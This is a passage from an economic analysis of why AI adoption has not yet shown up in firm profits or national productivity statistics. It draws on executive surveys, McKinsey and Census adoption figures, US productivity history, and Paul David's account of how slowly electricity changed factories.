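Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and about nine in ten reported no effect from AI at their firms so far. If the other tenth had become 10% more productive, and all firms were the same size, average productivity would have risen by only 1%.

Large companies are adopting AI faster than they are profiting from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That share is higher than the one in ten implied by the executives' survey, but the two surveys used different questions and covered different companies, and even a tiny effect on profit counts towards the 37%.

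Profit is also an imperfect sign of productivity. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs and then lowers its prices, customers benefit and profits may not change. But the lower prices would eventually show up as higher output per hour of work.

Use of AI among US businesses of all sizes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, the share would double in a little over two years, while the time horizon of the best models doubles in roughly four months. A firm counts as a user whether its staff write a few emails with AI or run whole departments with it, so the figures can miss increases in how heavily firms rely on it.

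National productivity is the broadest test. US output per hour has grown about 2% a year on average since the late 1940s, and grew nearly 3% a year in the decade after 1995, when companies were adopting computers and the internet. A few years of 3% growth would therefore not be unprecedented, and showing that AI had caused them would require detailed comparisons between industries. No official US measure shows growth close to the 13% a year needed for a century of progress in a decade.

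### The forty years that electricity took

Earlier technologies suggest that a long delay is normal. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly electricity changed American factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. Their share didn't pass half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

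Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power through the building. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often meant waiting until an old building was worth replacing. Computers took less time, but about 25 years still passed between the first microprocessor in 1971 and the faster productivity growth of the late 1990s.

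ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so companies have had four years to adapt to language models and less than two to adapt to agents that can do hours of work. Software reaches customers much faster than electric motors did, and firms don't need new buildings to use it. But even if AI took a quarter as long as electricity did, its main effect on productivity would not appear until the early 2030s.

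The lack of an effect so far is therefore weak evidence about how large AI's eventual effect will be, but stronger evidence about its effect today. If companies need years to reorganise before AI makes them more productive, people still set the pace at which technology spreads through the economy, even where AI writes the software.

Slow adoption and weak links would both keep the figures flat now, but their later effects would differ. If slow adoption is the obstacle, the firms that started using AI first should pull further ahead each year as they reorganise. If weak links are the obstacle, those firms should improve for a while and then level off until AI can do more of the tasks that still depend on people. Surveys that follow the same companies for several years could distinguish the two.
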